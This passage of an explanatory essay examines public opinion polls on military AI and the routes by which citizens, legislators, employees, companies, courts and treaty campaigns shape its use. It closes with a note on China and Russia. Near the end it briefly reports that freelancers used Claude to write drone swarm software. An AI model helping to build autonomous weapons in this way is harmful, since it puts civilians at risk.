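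| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous lethal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
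| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

Autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, usually by a clear margin. Using AI to pick targets for air strikes, the kind of use at issue in Minab and Gaza, was almost as popular as the harmless uses, and in Germany it was slightly more popular than the jamming drones. People seem to object mainly when no human is involved, but much less when a human is there to approve what the software suggests.

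Jungherr and colleagues write that the average rating for autonomous lethal force fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. They give the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. With that correction their statement holds, since the British average is below 4 and the other eight averages are above it. However, given the spread of answers among the 767 British participants who rated this use, the British average has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the true average for the British public could be exactly 4.

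The average can also be above 4 when most people disapprove. If 60 people in 100 choose 3 and the other 40 choose 7, the average is 4.6.

In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents answered "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People with a moral objection to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated. The averages in the table exclude people who rated none of the uses, so they probably slightly overstate public acceptance.

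The wording of the lethal item was fairly gentle. It describes a defence system that hits enemy units on a battlefield, so participants were judging a weapon that works, not one that misses its target and kills a civilian. The same participants strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions unless a human is in control, with averages of 6.05 out of 7 among Americans and 6.13 among Britons. Many people must have agreed with "never" and also rated an autonomous defence system as fairly appropriate. Perhaps they think of missile defence as an exception, or perhaps they find the general principle easier to agree with than to apply.

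### Why worried people support military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes that predict support for the six military uses of AI combined. Belief in AI's benefits to society was the strongest predictor (b = 0.45). Among people who gave the same answers on everything else, each additional point on the seven-point scale for AI's benefits predicted 0.45 points more support. Willingness to use military force was the second strongest predictor (b = 0.17).

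A moral objection to lethal autonomy barely predicted support for the six uses combined (−0.01). It predicted lower support for autonomous lethal force, but much less strongly than belief in AI's benefits predicted higher support. Campaigners against killer robots therefore can't assume that their supporters also oppose AI in targeting or intelligence.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (b = 0.10). The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does, or that people who follow the subject closely may see both large benefits and large risks.

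Another explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them. Someone who ticks high numbers throughout will appear to believe in AI's benefits, fear its risks and support its military use. This may have happened in Taiwan, where the average participant agreed that military force is never justified (5.48) and also that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks (5.31), though these answers might also come from people who condemn aggression but accept self-defence. Even a modest tendency to agree could produce the small association between perceived risk and support, so the association is weak evidence that fear of AI makes people want military AI.

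Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were somewhat more supportive. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose citizens have far more direct experience of these weapons.

### If other countries build them first

In 2025 Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up to strengthen America's technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against.

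This is an example of structural risk in public opinion. If the citizens of two rival countries all thought like Gallup's participants, neither country would have a majority for building such weapons while both publics believed that nobody had built them. Both would have a majority if each public believed that the other side had started, even if that belief were false. The weapons would be no safer in the second case. Many Americans may already have an enemy in mind, since 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

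Gallup's second question gave people a reason to build the weapons but no reason not to. If Gallup had asked them to suppose that other nations had signed a treaty banning the weapons, support might well have fallen below 39 per cent. The 14-point rise shows that many people hold their view loosely, but not that they could only move towards support.

### Wording and sponsors

Anyone who wants to quote American support for autonomous weapons can choose a figure between 21 and 71 per cent:

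| Poll | What people could support | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Letting AI weapons decide on their own to kill | 29% |
| Gallup | Developing autonomous weapons | 39% |
| Gallup | The same, if other nations do so first | 53% |
| ITIF | Research and development, even without deployment | 71% |

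The two ITIF figures come from the same people on the same day. The question that produced 21 per cent also let people choose to research the weapons without deploying them, and 49 per cent chose that. Gallup's basic question did not offer that option, which probably explains much of its higher figure. The question that produced 71 per cent mentioned defending against enemies who might use such weapons, and people could agree without accepting deployment.

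Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, commissioned Morning Consult to poll 2,200 adults in early March 2026. The poll's 29 per cent is the least reliable figure in the table. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows that the question began "Do you believe AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide" and called for a yes or no, but the answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Someone who wanted humans to decide, and had just agreed with a statement saying so, might have ticked "strongly agree" again without noticing the change. In the next question, only 13 per cent opposed requiring a human operator to approve lethal force.

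The poll's sponsor, ARI, had a stake in the subject. At the time, the Pentagon had barred the use of Anthropic's model because the company refused to allow it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of the company. That headline is fair about weapons but not about surveillance. In the poll, 57 per cent supported limits on government surveillance with AI. The 76 per cent in the press release is the share who were concerned about surveillance after reading that "some experts warn" about it.

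A sponsor can also influence a poll's message through its choice of headline. ITIF's headline is about companies' right to set limits on AI, which 53 per cent supported, while 29 per cent wanted companies to give the military full access. ITIF's memo on the same poll, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), leads with human control, which had much broader support. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the titles might think they described different polls.

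Sponsors also choose what surveys ask about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One stated aim was to learn how likely respondents thought a loss of control was. The question is sensible and the funding doesn't make the answers wrong, but a defence contractor might have asked about the danger of falling behind China. The survey of 272 experts had a less obvious sponsor, an Australian bank, which reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis.

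Many members of the public had barely heard of the issue they were asked about. In ITIF's poll, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. When ARI asked what the government should do if an AI company refuses to allow such uses, 31 per cent were unsure. All four public surveys predate the reports of the autonomous attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, so they cannot show whether those deaths have changed anyone's mind.

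Support for human control varies much less with the wording. In ITIF's poll, 79 per cent of Americans wanted a human to make the final decision. In ARI's, 75 per cent wanted "meaningful human judgment" and 72 per cent wanted an operator's approval. The sponsors have different interests, but both polls found large majorities. However, humans approved the strike on Minab, and Lavender's reviewers reportedly approved each name in about 20 seconds. Either process could satisfy someone who asks only that a human make the final decision. None of these polls covered how much time the human should have, or whether a warning about old intelligence should stop a strike.

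## How citizens can influence military use of AI

Citizens mostly have to influence military use of AI through people closer to the decisions, such as legislators, engineers, suppliers or journalists. For example, a voter who thinks a reviewer needs an hour to check a target, rather than 20 seconds, has no direct way to bring that about. The nine-country survey measured what people want from military AI, but not whether those wishes affect policy.

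### Legislatures

Legislators can question officials, write rules and refuse funding. In March 2026 more than 120 Democratic members of the US Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the strikes on Iran. They asked, among other things, whether AI had helped to select the school in Minab and whether a person had checked the target. The letter got these questions into the news, but the administration did not answer them publicly and had still released no findings six months later.

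The letter's main weakness was that Democrats were in the minority. Officials can ignore a letter, and normally only a committee's majority can force an answer with a subpoena. An election can therefore matter a good deal even if hardly any voters were thinking about AI, because the winners may gain subpoena power.

Refusing money is a stronger power but harder to use. In July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked debate on the annual defence bill. Senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of debate, but 60 votes were needed. The Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, gave President Trump's military actions involving Iran as one reason for blocking it, MeriTalk reported. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text agreed by negotiators from both chambers. It would authorise about $1.14 trillion and sets no limits on the Iran war, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion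 US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

Rules on military AI have done better, at least in committee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the Senate committee finished in June. It would require the Pentagon to:

- let human operators supervise these systems, and give them a way to intervene or shut a system down;
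- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- test systems in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A bill before the U.S. Congress applies the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability", which is broad enough to cover decision-support software such as Maven as well as drones. Democrats wrote most of this language, and the Republican majority accepted it.

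Some of these rules would have helped in the cases already described. Records of how planners selected the school would show what the software contributed. A collection of near-miss reports ought to include the incident involving the Chinese ship. Drones like those at Bakhmut, which nobody could stop, would have trouble meeting the first requirement. But none of the rules would require a commander to pause when warned that the intelligence is out of date. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that is supposed to oversee the testing.

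Negotiators often drop provisions from committee drafts, so the June text is better evidence of what senators in both parties would accept than of what the Pentagon must do. Incident reporting was probably the provision most likely to survive, since the House version contained a similar programme. Congress has legislated on the subject before. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable parts of the previous year's defence act.

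### Employees

Engineers can refuse to build military AI, and a company that has trouble replacing them may give way. In the best-known case, several thousand Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to stop supplying software to the military programme Project Maven. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen people resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

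The protesters got most of what they had asked of Google, but other companies continued the work for the Pentagon, and Maven grew into the system that American planners used in Iran. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development.

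Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, but for that time it kept one of the world's most capable AI companies out of openly declared weapons work, which is more than most petitions achieve. The pledge was voluntary, however, and employees could not enforce it once management changed its mind. Their bargaining position had also weakened. In 2018 managers held meetings to debate Maven with staff, but in 2024 the company fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

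A company's refusal stops a military AI project only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose four companies could do the work and each has a 70 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. In practice it may be lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies.

Refusals can still delay a project or leave the army with worse software. This may not protect civilians, because worse software for finding targets could lead to fewer strikes or to the same number of strikes with more mistakes.

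### Suppliers and their customers

A supplier's management, like its staff, can object to military uses of its AI, and Anthropic's did in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it wanted assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes".

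In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) examines one of the threats behind it, the use of a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude in it.

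Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued presence in its systems a national-security risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering whether to seek further review.

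The Pentagon had a respectable argument that a company shouldn't decide how a democracy fights, since voters can remove the politicians who make the law but not Anthropic's managers. But a company that accepts "all lawful purposes" leaves the limits to Congress, which has set few of them. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise its own directive on them.

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that it also allowed all lawful uses, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in one day. Claude became the most popular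 free app in Apple's American store.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The company then added an explicit bar on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. That was a quick result for a consumer boycott, but OpenAI kept the agreement, which campaigners wanted cancelled, and the new terms placed no further restrictions on weapons.

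The 295 per cent rise in deletions was less of a threat to OpenAI than it sounds. If 10,000 people delete an app on a normal day, a rise of that size means 39,500 deletions, from a product with hundreds of millions of users. Lost revenue is a better measure. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so about 830,000 subscribers would have to stay away for a year to cost the company the value of a $200 million contract. OpenAI has enough subscribers for that to be possible, but staying away for a year takes much more persistence than deleting an app in anger.

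Customers also had trouble finding an AI company whose product was not being used in the war. Many of those who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, which American forces were using in Iran that same week. They may still have been right to reward Anthropic for its refusal.

### Journalists and courts

People can't object to a decision they haven't heard about. In the Minab case, much of what the public knows came from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Press reports also gave legislators information they could use, such as the story of the analyst's note, which Senator Tim Kaine took up in July.

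Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures. It might have done so anyway, because commanders have their own reasons to avoid wasting missiles on schools. Anonymous officials can't easily settle the remaining questions, since each saw only part of the process and may have wanted to shift the blame.

American courts seldom judge the strikes themselves. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, and its owners sued. A federal appeals court refused to hear their claim in 2010, saying that such decisions belong to the elected branches of government. Families from Minab would probably meet the same obstacle if they sued.

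Courts have been more useful in forcing the release of documents. The journalist Azmat Khan and *The New York Times* used requests and lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, which the newspaper published in December 2021. A few months earlier, the newspaper had shown that a drone strike in Kabul, which the Pentagon had defended, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and began placing specialists in its commands.

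That is a stronger success than either the letter to Hegseth or the boycott, because it changed how the military staffed its operations. However, the Pentagon later cut nearly all of Central Command's team for this work, so the change did not last. A later administration can cut the jobs that a newspaper's disclosure led to, even though it cannot make the published document secret again.

### Treaty campaigns

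Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began campaigning in 2013, wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Groups like this can't vote at the United Nations, so they persuade sympathetic governments to propose rules, then try to make it embarrassing for others to refuse.

Citizens' efforts to influence military use of AI have done very well in UN votes, but the resolutions are not binding and governments can change sides. In 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour that year and against a similar resolution in 2025.

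Most of the talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that countries start negotiating rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

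The proposal then grew weaker over the week. The table follows *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules.

| When | What countries would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify existing law |
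| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the first version. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and they objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text. He clearly takes a side, but the Associated Press story that ABC carried also describes both countries as wanting more freedom to act.

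The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, though she admitted that people could see it less favourably. The campaigners called it watered down. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, under which diplomats were to produce only "elements" of an instrument. But every country keeps its veto for two more years, and nobody has promised that the outcome will be binding.

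Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners against landmines and the governments that supported them did this after the convention produced only weak rules on mines in 1996. Those governments negotiated a complete ban, which 122 countries signed in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the use and production of mines fell sharply, and the stigma influenced even some countries outside the treaty.

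The landmine ban also shows how fear of an enemy can undo such a norm. Since 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have moved to leave the ban because of the threat from Russia. An outside treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and compliance would be harder to inspect. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs a person's approval today may not need it after a software update.

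### Does public opinion constrain defence policy?

Political scientists have tested in different ways whether public opinion affects decisions to use military force, and got different answers. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran an experiment in which current and former members of the Israeli parliament considered an imaginary military operation. The politicians were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it. Because the researchers varied public support at random, the difference cannot come from politicians having persuaded the public first.

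*Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page, 2005) compared what American officials wanted over nearly three decades with the earlier views of business leaders, experts, trade unions and the general public. Business leaders appeared to have the most influence, and the public little or none. If the same holds for military AI, a few technology executives may influence policy more than public opinion does.

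The two findings can be reconciled, because whether to go to war is a simple question that voters notice, while foreign policy as a whole includes thousands of decisions they never hear about. Christopher Wlezien's research on American budgets supports this reading. He compared the public to a thermostat, because people ask for less defence spending after it has gone up and more after it has gone down. Congress tends to respond, so voters influence total spending, but this gives them no say in how the Pentagon connects its databases.

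Voters never hear about many of the kinds of decisions that mattered at Minab, such as how often to recheck an old entry. Secrecy makes this worse. The public learned of the attack near Bakhmut about two years after it reportedly happened, too late for objections to affect that test.

Deference to leaders also limits citizens' influence. Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) argues that Americans tend to take their views on wars from their own party's politicians. So far, voters in both parties agree that a human should have the final say over lethal force. If a president said that this rule helped China, many of his supporters might change their minds, as some of Gallup's participants did when foreign weapons were mentioned.

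Citizens have more influence than these limits suggest, because it does not depend only on elections. An army needs software that private companies write, and those companies need staff and customers. Google and OpenAI both changed course within months or days, faster than any election could have forced them to. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at the two companies signed an open letter backing Anthropic's restrictions on military use. The letter did not save Anthropic's contract, but the Pentagon now knows that demanding unrestricted use can lead to a public dispute and two lawsuits.

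Nearly every government says it wants human control, partly because the public supports it. But governments can meet this demand too easily, by giving someone an approval button and 20 seconds to press it. The landmine campaign had the advantage that anyone could tell whether a country had stopped using mines. A demand for a minimum review time, or for a halt when intelligence is out of date, would be less popular as a slogan but much harder to meet with an empty gesture.

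### China and Russia

Chinese and Russian citizens have few of these channels. Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces since 2022, and neither country has an independent legislature or courts that could force the army to release its records. An engineer in Beijing who organised a petition like the one at Google would risk much more than losing their job. Chinese participants in the nine-country survey were among the most favourable to military AI. But it's hard to know how freely they answered, and even harder to see how a different answer would have reached the army.

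In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks argues that autocrats who answer to party officials or military officers with the power to remove them are more cautious about war than those who do not. But this constraint comes from the leader's colleagues rather than from citizens, and those colleagues may be as keen on autonomous weapons as the leader is.

Citizens can also leave the country. Russia's digital minister said at the end of 2022 that about 100,000 information-technology specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year. The government had already exempted many such workers from being called up, which suggests that it took the loss seriously. The departures did not stop Russia from developing autonomous drones. The freelancers whom Anthropic caught writing swarm software apparently did so willingly, and Claude did some of the work that departed programmers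 might have done.

This imbalance gives armies in democracies their best argument against public limits. If only one side's citizens can impose restrictions, the restrictions may help the other side. The argument has some force when a limit makes a weapon less effective, as when an army requires a radio link that the enemy can jam. It does not explain the American position in Geneva very well, since the treaty under discussion would have applied to Russia too, although Russia might have refused to join or cheated. It is also a weak argument against requiring armies to recheck old target records before a planned strike. Rechecking might occasionally give a real target time to escape, but an air force that destroys a school by mistake wastes a missile and loses much international support.
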